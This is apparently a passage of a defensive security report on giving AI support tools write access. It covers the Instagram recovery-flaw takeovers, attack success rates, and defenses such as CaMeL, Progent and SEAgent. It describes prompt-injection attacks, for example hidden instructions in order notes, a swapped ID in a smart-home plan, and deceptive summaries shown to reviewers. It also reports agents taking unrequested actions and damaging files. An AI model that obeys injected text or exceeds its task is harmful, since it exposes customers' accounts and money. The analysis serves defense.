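An average success rate describes the risk from one attempt, but an attacker can make many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63 percent in 100 and 95 percent in 300. Repetition also hurts the company when there is no attacker, because the more times the tool handles an honest customer's request, the less likely it is to be right every time.

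Real attempts aren't fully independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. The table compares its estimates with measured rates. The measured rates for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from the tests already described.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
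| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula's estimate is fairly close for small numbers of attempts but much too high for large ones. This is probably because, as with pass^k, the average combines situations in which attacks almost never succeed with others in which they often do. After 100 attempts, attackers have already succeeded in most of the vulnerable situations, and further attempts are mainly made in those where attacks rarely succeed.

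This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can choose where to attack. Someone who finds that a tool makes few mistakes with refunds but many with coupons will ask for coupons. The 0.2 percent for Opus 5 is also an average over many attacks, most of which fail. Once an attacker finds a wording that succeeds, it is likely to work on the next account far more than 0.2 percent of the time. Other people can then copy it, as videos on Telegram spread the Instagram method.

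A company can make retrying harder by limiting the number of attempts, if it can tell that they come from the same person. David C also advises logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to refine an attack and the failures may give an early warning. If Meta's account is right, this would not have helped on Instagram, because the tool accepted the attackers' requests and no calls failed.

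### Falling success rates

Supporters of write access can reply that these numbers are improving quickly. On the same test, attackers' success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent against Opus 5. Anthropic introduced that test because its models had nearly reached the top score on the previous one. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers failed in all 129 scenarios where Opus 5 used a web browser with Anthropic's safeguards. Google's recent results suggest that it can also get the rate this low.

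The progress is real, but some risk may remain even though no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. If attackers could succeed in 2.3 percent of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still have about a 5 percent chance of containing no successes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that developers may never fully solve prompt injection.

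A new model does not always improve on the last in every respect. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted how these models refuse dangerous requests after seeing them become less resistant to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. Attackers are also improving. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warned that they now use long passages resembling computer code, which models mistake for genuine instructions.

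How much a lower success rate helps depends on what the attacker stands to gain. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1 percent success rate as a meaningful risk. Suppose an attempt costs an attacker 1 dollar in time and computing and succeeds 0.2 percent of the time. If success brings a 60-dollar refund, each attempt returns 12 cents on average, so the attacker loses money. If it brings a username that resells for 10,000 dollars, each attempt returns 20 dollars on average. Even if developers cut the success rate to a tenth of that, an attempt on the username would return 2 dollars on average, twice its cost.

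## Least privilege for a tool that takes requests in conversation

A company can discourage attackers by making their attempts fail more often or by making a successful attempt worth less. It depends mostly on model developers to make attempts fail, but it can decide for itself what a deceived model can change. The main rules for deciding this are older than language models, because companies have long had to limit what employees and ordinary programs can do to their records.

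### Least privilege and separation of duties

The standard statement of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which applies the rule to every user and every program. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) extends the tutorial's principles to language models. Extra rights that a program receives for one action should end with that action. Software should also check every access, even when all earlier ones in the conversation were harmless.

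The best-known computer model of separation of duties comes from a 1987 paper by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. They argued that security research had served the military's need for secrecy and neglected the main need of businesses, correct records. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* lists the three parts of their proposal: separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

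A well-formed transaction is an approved procedure that keeps the records consistent, such as one that debits one account whenever it credits another. People can change data only through such procedures. *Integrity*, a Purdue University lecture on the model, explains that this restriction applies even to authorized users. For example, a bookkeeper who is allowed to post payments still can't type in a new balance.

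Separation of duties prevents anyone from completing a fraud alone. *Commercial Security*, a text from the University of Cambridge, gives the example of a stockroom where nobody may both enter new stock and check it out, since someone who did both could take goods and adjust both entries. The rule can also apply case by case. A clerk may prepare payment vouchers and issue checks, but may not do both for the same voucher.

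In a support tool, the model can submit a refund request while separate code approves or rejects it. A second copy of the model would be a poor replacement for that code, because text that manipulates one copy will probably manipulate the other. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that bypassed a defense by compromising the model meant to detect them.

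### A tool with no fixed program

A phone app's developer writes it for a fixed purpose and requests the permissions it needs. Anyone who doubts that a flashlight app needs the user's contacts can examine its code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an AI agent has no such program to examine, because it works out its steps separately for each request.

Their example is an agent that uses GitLab through a browser. A user tells it to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires only reading. Software would have to predict the access each request requires from a sentence of ordinary English. By the second request, the agent may also have read text from strangers that could distort the prediction. Clearing its memory first would be safer, but the agent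 would lose what it had learned.

Least privilege is easier to apply to a support desk than to a general assistant. The company knows most of the requests it will get and usually has a written procedure for each, so it can work out in advance which rights a refund or a reset needs. But it can't predict which procedure a customer will want next, so a tool that offers 20 procedures tends to hold the rights for all 20 throughout the conversation. Someone who starts with a question about delivery can then ask to change the recovery address. To avoid this, the company can have one component that only identifies the request, then start a new session with just the rights for that procedure.

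### Narrowing what each call can do

The design of a function determines how much a deceived model can do with it. Here are three ways to let a model send a reset link:

| What the model can call | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Run any database command | Everything in the database |
| Send a reset link for this account to this address | The account and the destination, unless code checks the address |
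| Send a reset link for this account | The account only; code looks up the address |

Where possible, removing a value from a call is safer than checking it. The last version cannot contain the mistake that Meta blamed for the Instagram takeovers, because the call doesn't accept an address that a developer would have to remember to compare with the one on file.

The tool's key matters as much as its functions. It should permit an action only if the company allows support tools to take it, the user is allowed to take it, and the task needs it. ServiceNow's default of running an agent with the employee's roles meets the second condition, but an administrator who reports a broken printer doesn't need to lend the tool an administrator's powers. A key limited to printer problems would have been useless to an impostor who wanted to create a new administrator account. A locked-out customer has almost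 no permissions, so the key should permit little more than starting recovery.

The key should also expire when the task ends. Zhang and colleagues go further and propose creating a new agent for each task and discarding it afterward, so that an instruction injected during one task cannot influence the next.

Code has to check each call, even when the conversation looks sensible. OpenAI advises companies that authorization controls "must remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned".

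A company can also separate reading from acting. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a second model that has no tools. In a support desk, the second model could read a long complaint with attachments and return only an order number and a reason from a fixed list. An instruction hidden in the complaint might make the second model return the wrong reason, but that model could not pass the instruction on to the first.

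### A recovery tool under the Rule of Two

Meta published its own rule for limiting agents several months before the Instagram takeovers. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection:

- **A.** It processes untrustworthy input.
- **B.** It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
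- **C.** It can change records or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act on its own. It requires supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

A public account-recovery tool has all three properties, because strangers write to it (A), it reaches account records (B), and it sends links or changes addresses (C). To remove A, the company would have to accept requests only from people it trusts, but it can't yet tell whether a locked-out customer is one of them. Without B, the tool could only explain the procedure in general terms. Without C, it could look at the account and draft a case for staff, which is level 3. A company that wants the tool to do more than that must supervise it.

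In Meta's example of a public travel assistant, a person confirms every reservation or payment. That person can be the customer, because the main danger comes from web pages the assistant reads. In account recovery, the supposed customer may be a thief who would confirm the request, so validation has to come from someone else or from code, such as a check that links go only to the address on file. If Meta counted its address check as reliable validation, the Instagram assistant met the rule's terms and still let strangers into accounts.

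The rule is also too coarse for deciding which changes a tool should make. A tool that refunds the original card and one that sends money to any bank account both have all three properties, but they expose the company to very different losses. Meta warns that the rule doesn't address excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes, and says companies should use it alongside least privilege.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

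In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a working implementation of Willison's idea. Suppose a customer writes, "Refund the broken item in my last order."

1. A planning model receives the request and a description of the tools, but no order data. It writes a short program that fetches the last order, finds the broken item and refunds it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the order.
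3. A second model with no tools reads the order and its notes and picks out the broken item.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from. Before the refund, it applies any policies the company has written, for instance that the item must come from the customer's own order.

Suppose someone hides "also send 500 dollars to this account" in a note on the order. The planning model never reads the note, and the program has no step that sends 500 dollars. Untrusted text can affect which planned branch runs, but it can't add a step. Security researchers call this control-flow integrity.

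An injected instruction can still corrupt the values in a planned step. Ji and colleagues showed this with a smart-home assistant running CaMeL. The owner asked it to give their daughter access to the house, using an ID from a recent message. An injected instruction replaced the ID with the attacker's, so the assistant followed its plan but gave the attacker access. CaMeL can prevent this only if someone has written a policy specifying which sources may supply an ID.

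Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models, in systems where one agent delegates work to others. They used no policies, so the test measured only the planning. Attackers' average success rate fell from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. The remaining attacks succeeded because one agent copied untrusted text into its instructions to another, whose planning model then treated it as trusted. A support tool that passes a written case summary from a reception agent to a refund agent has the same weakness. When the researchers made agents send such text through a separate channel, all 949 attacks on each model failed.

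The protection reduces the number of tasks completed, mainly because the planning model can't respond to what is in the data. In a test with 112 tasks about industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so it may shrink as models improve.

In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) measured a similar loss on AgentDojo, a common test in which agents handle email, banking, travel and workplace chat. With Alibaba's Qwen3-max, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 43.1 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 66.3 percent for the undefended model. It also took almost 13 times as long in a timing test. Li and colleagues were promoting a competing system, but their result agrees with that of Peters-Gill and colleagues, who built on CaMeL.

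The guarantee also depends on the interpreter. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the interpreter can label a value as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it, a flaw that other researchers found.

Many support desks could get most of CaMeL's protection without a planning model. If the procedure for broken items is always the same, a developer can write the program once, and a model only has to identify the item and the reason. The company would then need CaMeL's flexible planning only for requests that fit no procedure, and good policies are also hardest to write for those requests.

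### Progent: rules that cannot loosen themselves

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the model plan as it goes but checks each tool call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and sets conditions on the values passed to it, such as "allow a refund if the item is the lamp and the amount is at most 60 dollars". Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as it gets more information.

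An attacker might deceive that model into proposing a harmful rule. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any combination of values can satisfy a set of conditions. Progent adopts new rules automatically only if they allow no calls that the current rules block. If the model proposes lowering the refund limit from 60 to 40 dollars, the change takes effect at once. If it proposes raising the limit to 100 dollars, the solver finds that the new rules would allow an 80-dollar refund, which the current rules block, so the change needs approval.

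On AgentDojo, Progent cut attackers' success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent without much effect on ordinary tasks. Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion of permissions automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of the proposed changes needed approval.

On another test, attackers' success rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Most of the remaining attacks used tools that the model writing the rules had allowed because their names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules stopped these attacks too. Progent also did well in an independent test with attacks that adapted to each defense, although *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that vague requests generally left agents more exposed.

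*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand.

### Mandatory access control: tracing where a request came from

Under mandatory access control, a central policy governs everyone, and users and programs can't make their own exceptions. Ji and colleagues adapted this idea for AI agents in a system named SEAgent. Developers label each tool by properties such as how much harm it can do and whether its output comes from an unverified source. As the agent works, SEAgent records how information moves between tools and blocks any call that would complete a forbidden path, such as one from unverified outside text to a sensitive change.

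None of the attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against SEAgent, while 39.1 percent succeeded against the undefended agent. In a test of ordinary requests, the share of correct tool calls fell from 73.0 to 68.3 percent.

Suppose a customer emails a complaint about the lamp, and the company has labeled incoming email as unverified. SEAgent would block any refund that followed from the email, even if the complaint was honest. The company could relabel email as trusted, which would remove the protection, or have the system ask a person each time. SEAgent lets that person choose to always allow the same pattern, which creates a permanent exception.

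The table compares the three systems. The researchers used different models, so the figures don't show which system is best.

| | CaMeL | Progent | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee, if the software and rules are correct | Outside text can't add a step to the plan | The set of allowed calls can't grow without approval | No call completes a forbidden path |
| Call that no rule or plan covers | Doesn't run | Blocked | Allowed |
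| Successful attacks on AgentDojo, before and after | 21.2% → 0% (Li and colleagues) | 39.9% → 1.0% (Shi and colleagues) | 39.1% → 0% (Ji and colleagues) |
| Ordinary work, before and after | 66.3% → 43.1% of tasks | Little change | 73.0% → 68.3% of calls correct |

### When the requester is the attacker

These results mostly concern an honest user whose agent reads something hostile, such as an employee who asks a tool to process a supplier's email containing someone else's bank details. In the Instagram case, the attacker made the request. CaMeL's planning model would have treated "link my new email address" as a trusted instruction and written a program to do it, and Progent's model would have written a rule allowing it. Shi and colleagues say they assume a benign user. Ji and colleagues count malicious users as a threat, and SEAgent keeps each user's history separate, but they did not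 test it against such users.

A support tool for the public therefore can't derive its permissions from the customer's requests. The company has to write them in advance, and the code has to take facts such as prices and addresses from the company's records. Progent supports this with fixed rules that override the generated ones. A company with a short list of procedures can also build the same limits directly into its functions.

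### A refund with a cap

Suppose the 60-dollar lamp was part of a 200-dollar order that also included a 140-dollar chair. The customer has logged in, and the company lets its tool refund items that cost up to 100 dollars. The model can call one refund function, to which it supplies the item and a reason from a fixed list. Code does the rest:

1. It takes the customer's identity from the login, using a key that expires with the conversation.
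2. It confirms that the item belongs to this customer and is within the return window.
3. It looks up the price paid and refuses if that is above 100 dollars.
4. It reserves the item's only refund, and refuses if an earlier request has already done so.
5. It sends the 60 dollars to the card that paid.
6. It records the request and the result in a log that the tool can't edit.

Step 4 follows ToolFence, which reserves a permitted payment before making it. If two identical requests arrive together, only one can get the reservation. If the connection fails, the reservation stays in place until someone knows whether the money went out, so a second attempt can't pay twice. In ToolFence's payment example, the amount and recipient come from the user's authenticated request. That suits someone paying their own bill, but a person claiming a refund would gain by changing the amount or recipient.

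Now suppose an attacker controls every call the model makes:

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Refund a neighbor's order | Step 2 refuses |
| Refund the lamp three times | The customer receives 60 dollars once |
| Refund 150 dollars for the lamp | Impossible; the call has no place for an amount |
| Send the money to another card | Impossible; the call has no place for a card |
| Refund the chair | Step 3 refuses |
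| Refund a lamp that arrived intact | The customer wrongly receives 60 dollars |

The company can lose at most 60 dollars on this order, instead of the full 200. But the cap applies to each item separately. If the order had contained the lamp and two 70-dollar rugs, the attacker could have claimed all three and recovered the full 200 dollars. So the company also needs to limit the total each customer can claim.

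The design doesn't detect a lie about the lamp, so the company has to accept some fraud or have employees examine suspicious claims. But a thief who has broken into someone's account gains little from a refund, because the money goes back to the owner's card.

### A change of recovery email

For a change of recovery address, the model gets a function that takes no values at all. It opens a page on the company's own site, outside the conversation, where the following happens:

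1. Code asks the customer to authenticate again, with a passkey or with both a password and a second factor. The model receives none of this.
2. The customer types the new address on the page. Code sends a confirmation code there to make sure the address works.
3. Code warns every address already on file and observes any waiting period the company has set.
4. A separate program confirms that the earlier steps succeeded for this account, then replaces the address. The support tool has no key to this program.
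5. The program adds the change to the log.

This is separation of duties between pieces of software. The model can request the change, but other code judges the evidence and makes it.

If the customer is locked out, the page asks for the recovery evidence the account requires, such as a saved code and a second code sent to the phone on file. If the customer doesn't have it, the model can open a case for an employee but can't mark the evidence as sufficient, so some real owners will still be locked out at this point.

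An attacker who fully controls the model can open the page, which anyone could also do from the site's help menu. With this design, the request that worked on Instagram would have led to a demand for a passkey. The address typed in the chat would have had no effect, because the tool has no write access to the recovery address. But the tool also saves the company less work, since it mainly finds the right page and explains what to do there.

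A deceived model can still mislead an honest customer. For example, hidden text in an old message might cause it to send the customer to a fake page or ask for a login code. Shi and colleagues leave attacks that change what an agent says outside Progent's scope. A company can reduce this risk by having software rather than the model display the link, and a passkey won't work on a fake site. But a customer who trusts the chat may still share a login code.

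### Faulty checks, broad rules and growing permissions

Both designs trust a small amount of code instead of the model. If the program in step 4 confirms that someone has authenticated, but not that they did so for the account they want to change, an attacker could log in to their own account and replace the address on someone else's. Developers can find this kind of mistake by logging in as one customer and trying every function on another customer's records. But this test finds a fault only if someone thinks to try the right combination, and Instagram and GitLab both released code that lacked a necessary check.

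Code can also enforce a bad rule. Suppose the list of refund reasons includes "other", which allows refunds after the return window because employees wanted a way to make exceptions. A deceived model could choose "other" every time. Removing that option would send more honest customers to staff, so the company will face pressure to keep it and add more exceptions.

Permissions can also become dangerous in combination. For example, the company might add a function that changes the address for its newsletter, when an existing function already sends reset links to the address on file. Each function seems harmless, but if both use the same field in the customer record, the model can now change the address and then send a reset link there. The Tymshare compiler had a similar flaw. Checking every pair of functions means reviewing 45 pairs for 10 functions and 190 for 20.

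The enforcement systems can accumulate permissions too. SEAgent keeps permanent exceptions, and ToolFence reuses the general form of calls that a reviewing model approved in earlier sessions, though it checks the values again. Progent requires approval to expand its rules, but someone who approves many small expansions can end up with a very broad set of rules.

A company could apply Progent's comparison to its own software updates. Before each release, it would check whether the tool could make any call that the previous version blocked, and an employee would have to approve each newly allowed call. The company could also have permissions expire unless someone renewed them. The comparison would flag the newsletter function as new, but the reviewer would still have to find out which other programs use that address.

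## Reversal, limits and human approval

Even careful rules let some wrong changes through, so a company also has to ask what happens afterward. Three questions decide whether a change is reversible:

1. Can the company restore the record?
2. Can it undo the harm that the wrong record caused?
3. Will someone who can act on the mistake notice it in time?

A change is reversible only if the answer to all three questions is yes. A company that asks only the first will call almost every change reversible, because software can usually write an old value back.

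### Restoring a record and undoing the harm

*CoAgent* (2026), which describes software for coordinating several AI agents, explains that a change can destroy the information needed to undo it. Each of its tools therefore has separate parts for saving the old state, making the change and restoring the old state. If a support tool overwrites a recovery address without saving the old one, the company can't restore it. Some operations, such as executing a payment, can't be reversed.

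Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have saved the whole earlier state. Whoever made the change must be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed version.

Even when an undo command works, it can erase later changes that should have been kept. In one test, a second writer edited a file after an AI agent had changed it, and restoring the saved copy erased the second writer's work. Likewise, if a company restored a customer's whole record from last week, it would also undo the correction that the customer made to their delivery address yesterday. The company should restore only the field that the tool got wrong.

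If the company cannot restore things exactly as they were, it may be able to compensate the victim. Compensation works well for lost money, but it is a poor substitute for privacy once a stranger has read someone's messages.

People can easily overestimate what can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools from real products into five classes, ranging from tools that change nothing to tools whose effects are irreversible. Sufi then rated 148 of them again, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Compared with the draft ratings, the new ones classed 67 tools as harder to undo and only six as easier. Sufi left two others unrated for lack of evidence. Both were Stripe functions, one that converts currency and one that sets up a recipient for payments.

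### Six changes compared

| Change | Restore the record? | Undo the harm? | Who would notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store credit | Yes, by canceling it | Yes, until the customer spends it | The company, if it checks; the customer has no reason to complain |
| Refund to the original card | Partly; the company can record that the customer owes the money | Only if the customer pays it back | The company, if it checks |
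| Instant bank transfer | No; the payment is final | Only if the recipient still has the money and returns it, or a bank freezes it | The payer, often too late |
| New payee | Yes, by deleting it | Yes, until the first payment | Whoever reviews that payment, or an owner who reads a notice |
| Password reset by a stranger | Yes, with another reset that also ends open sessions | Access, yes; privacy, no | The owner, at the next login |
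| Replaced recovery address | Yes, if the company kept the old one | Access, once the company accepts who the owner is; privacy, no | The owner, if a notice goes to the old address |

The first two changes are fairly safe because the company knows who has the money and how much it can lose. An instant transfer is riskier. According to the Federal Reserve's *Fraud and instant payments*, it finishes in seconds, the payer can't cancel it, and the recipient can withdraw the money immediately.

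The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes a team that asks banks to freeze money stolen through fraudulent transfers. In 3,900 cases in 2025, the team got $679 million of $1,164 million frozen, or 58 percent. The share was 61 percent for transfers within the United States, according to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, so the share for international transfers was about 52 percent. These figures probably overstate how much victims of a typical theft recover, because they cover only cases the team took up and a freeze doesn't yet return the money. Banks also have less time to stop an instant transfer than a slower one.

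A payee added by mistake does no harm until someone pays it, so the company can completely undo the mistake before the first payment. That payment may be a month away if the payee is a supplier with a monthly invoice, or a few seconds away if the same tool can also send money.

The Instagram takeovers show how a password reset can fail the second test. Meta could cancel links and make owners log in again, but it listed direct messages, birth dates and linked services among the information intruders might have reached. It said it did not know what, if anything, they had accessed.

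Victims who notice a problem also need a way to act on it. Jane Wong, the researcher who lost a secondary account, saw that the password had changed and received reset attempts for a day, according to CPO Magazine. Other victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human about their problem. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a related problem in incidents involving AI agents. People could in principle have stopped an agent partway through its work, but the opportunity passed before anyone could use it.

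### A break-even rule

Let s be what the company saves per request by letting the tool make the change, p the chance that the change is wrong, and L the loss that remains after any reversal. Write access pays when

s > p × L

Here p counts only mistakes beyond those that employees would make, and L includes losses to customers as well as to the company. Dividing s by L gives the highest value of p at which access is still worthwhile.

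The table applies the rule to a $60 refund and to a change of recovery address. All the inputs are invented except the last loss. The refund saves three minutes of an employee's time and the address change saves ten, with that time valued at $30 an hour.

| Change | Saving (s) | Loss after reversal (L) | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund, nothing recovered | $1.50 | $60 | 2.5% |
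| Refund, a third recovered | $1.50 | $40 | 3.75% |
| Recovery address, owner back within a day | $5 | $100 | 5% |
| Recovery address, owner never gets back in | $5 | $5,000 | 0.1% |
| Recovery address, thief steals the average reported to the FBI | $5 | $76,500 | 0.0065% |

The last loss figure is the average across about 4,700 account-takeover complaints, which the FBI says involved 359.7 million dollars in 2025. People who lose small amounts are less likely to complain, so the average probably overstates the usual loss. Still, a tool that could expose customers to the average loss would have to make fewer than one wrong change in 15,300.

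Being able to reverse mistakes matters far more for changes to recovery addresses than for refunds. Recovering a third of the money raises the acceptable error rate for refunds by half, while getting owners back into their accounts within a day instead of never raises the acceptable error rate for address changes fiftyfold. A company that wants its tool to change recovery addresses might therefore do better to improve its appeals process than its model.

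The rule has an ethical weakness because it treats one customer who loses $5,000 the same as a thousand who lose $5 each. A company that cares how losses fall on individuals should set a stricter limit for changes that can ruin someone.

### What happens under attack

The rule also assumes that p stays roughly constant, but an attacker who finds a flaw will exploit it with as many requests as possible.

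Under attack, the loss is better described by

loss = successful misuses per day × days until the company stops them × loss left per misuse

TechRepublic's *Meta Instagram Recovery Flaw Exposed More Than 20,000 Accounts* gives the dates and the count needed for the first two terms. April 17 to May 31 is 44 days, and 20,225 accounts divided by 44 is about 460 a day (or 450 if the first and last days both count in full). This rate is a maximum because Meta's count is a maximum.

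Suppose the tool also handled 10,000 honest requests a day and saved 5 dollars on each, for a total of 50,000 dollars a day. With 460 takeovers a day, the tool would cost more than it saved if the average takeover did more than about 109 dollars of damage. The loss would grow each day the misuse continued. Stopping the misuse after a week would have limited the takeovers to about 3,220 accounts.

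The number of accounts taken each day probably varied. Krebs on Security reported that word of the method began to spread on several Telegram channels only on May 31. If attackers had taken 100 accounts a day for 42 days, they would have had to take about 8,000 a day over the last two days to reach the total. Stopping them after a week would then have limited the number of victims to 700. A flaw that a few people exploit quietly can cause widespread harm within hours of publication, so a company can't infer from a low early rate that it has time to investigate.

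### Caps, rate limits, delays and notices

A spending cap reduces the loss per misuse. FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service, was designed to let banks limit the value of a transaction according to risk and reject payments to listed accounts. Before its launch, the Federal Reserve was also considering limits on the total value or number of payments in a day. Daily limits matter because the FBI has seen account takeovers with 50 or more transfers to different accounts at the same time. If the only limit is 100 dollars per payment, 50 transfers can still take 5,000 dollars. A daily limit of 300 dollars per customer stops the attacker at 300. Caps also mean that honest customers with large claims, such as someone whose 140-dollar chair arrived broken, have to wait for an employee.

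Rate limits reduce how often a tool can be misused each day. A limit per customer would have done little on Instagram, where each takeover could involve a different victim, so the company needs a limit across all accounts. Suppose it normally replaces 50 recovery addresses a day for people who can't log in, and it stops the tool at 100. Over 44 days, attackers could take at most 4,400 accounts. They would probably take far fewer, because reaching the limit on the first day should prompt someone to investigate. However, attackers could use up all 100 replacements early in the day, and real owners would then have to wait for staff.

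A waiting period gives the owner time to stop a change before it does harm. Google's *Learn why your account recovery request is delayed* says Google may delay a recovery request for 6 hours to 30 days, depending on the risk. During the delay, Google alerts the owner through the recovery phone and email so that they can refuse the request. It also watches for a successful login and cancels requests that seem to come from a hijacker.

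The delay can add up to a lot of waiting for honest people. Suppose 10,000 people ask to recover an account and everyone waits three days. If 100 of them are thieves, and 60 of the 100 owners they target see the alert and object, the other 9,900 people together wait 29,700 days, or 495 days for each theft the delay prevents. Google reduces the waiting by making the delay depend on risk, though a customer traveling with a new phone may look risky and wait longest. Even six hours could be too long for an employee locked out during a night shift.

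Google also delays some changes by people who are already logged in. According to Google's *Verify it's you when you complete a sensitive action*, someone who buys a product or adds a forwarding address in Gmail may have to confirm the action with a device that has been registered to the account for at least seven days. If they can't, Google may block the action for a week. This prevents a thief from using a phone they have just added as proof, but it also prevents an owner from using a phone that has just replaced a broken one.

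Notices help people find misuse sooner, and they cost almost nothing to send. If Meta had sent a warning to the old address of each of 460 victims a day, and only 1 percent had reported the misuse, it would have had four or five reports on the first day. Someone would still have had to read them and see the pattern.

The notice also has to give the customer a way to fix an unwanted change. NIST suggests a button or contact address that lets the customer quickly disable a login method added by mistake. After recovery information changes, Google may offer to send codes to the previous phone or email address for another seven days, so an owner whose account was taken over can regain access.

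A customer may be replacing an email address because someone else can read it. Keeping the old address active for another week would help that intruder, and a button that restored it would let them undo the customer's change. The button would be safer if it froze further changes until the company had checked who owns the account. A notice sent to the old address also can't help a customer who really has lost access to it.

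### What a reviewer needs to see

A company can also have a person approve each change. In banking, dual control means one employee prepares a payment and another releases it. The Federal Reserve recommends dual approval for certain payments because it adds a pause and a check before the money leaves. The Federal Reserve also tells businesses to confirm any change in a supplier's account details by calling a phone number they already have on file.

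The phone call makes the second person useful against fraud. An employee who sees only the form a colleague filled in may catch a typing error, but a forged invoice will look the same to both of them.

A support reviewer needs evidence from outside the conversation. The screen should show the old and new values side by side, how the requester authenticated, what the change would let them do next, and whether the company could undo it. Code should fill in these facts from company records. If the model writes the summary and has been deceived, the summary will mislead the reviewer too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks that show reviewers harmless-looking summaries.

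In the Instagram case, a reviewer who read the true statement "customer confirmed the email address with a code" would probably have approved the reset. Seeing that the address had never belonged to the account would have given the reviewer a reason to stop.

Current AI agents often give reviewers too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. In 80, the user had let the agent run without asking for approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle approval prompts, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action.

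Clearer screens may not be enough, though. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people using a redesigned display found an agent's errors faster and felt more confident but were no more accurate.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent test of human approval. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused early in a session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

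Anthropic had an interest in this result because it sells the product and wanted to justify replacing the prompts with its automated check. The testers also had little to lose, since they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. But low stakes make it harder to explain the decline within sessions, because they were the same from start to end. Real users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, though most of those requests are probably safe.

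In the same data, tired reviewers added little to a good automated check. They stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

People also approve actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the task. Participants who had to decide on every action still approved 40 percent of those. About a third of these participants agreed to $12 travel insurance or a $25 airport lounge pass.

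Another group first wrote standing rules, but chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 81 percent of them. They then approved 67 percent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Nobody spent real money, and some participants may have approved actions because they liked the extra help, not by mistake. Still, the result suggests that asking customers to confirm purchases won't reliably keep a tool within their original request.

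In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a hidden error. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 errors (39 percent). In 79 percent of the misses, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Careful review also takes time, and tasks on which participants caught the error took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the others.

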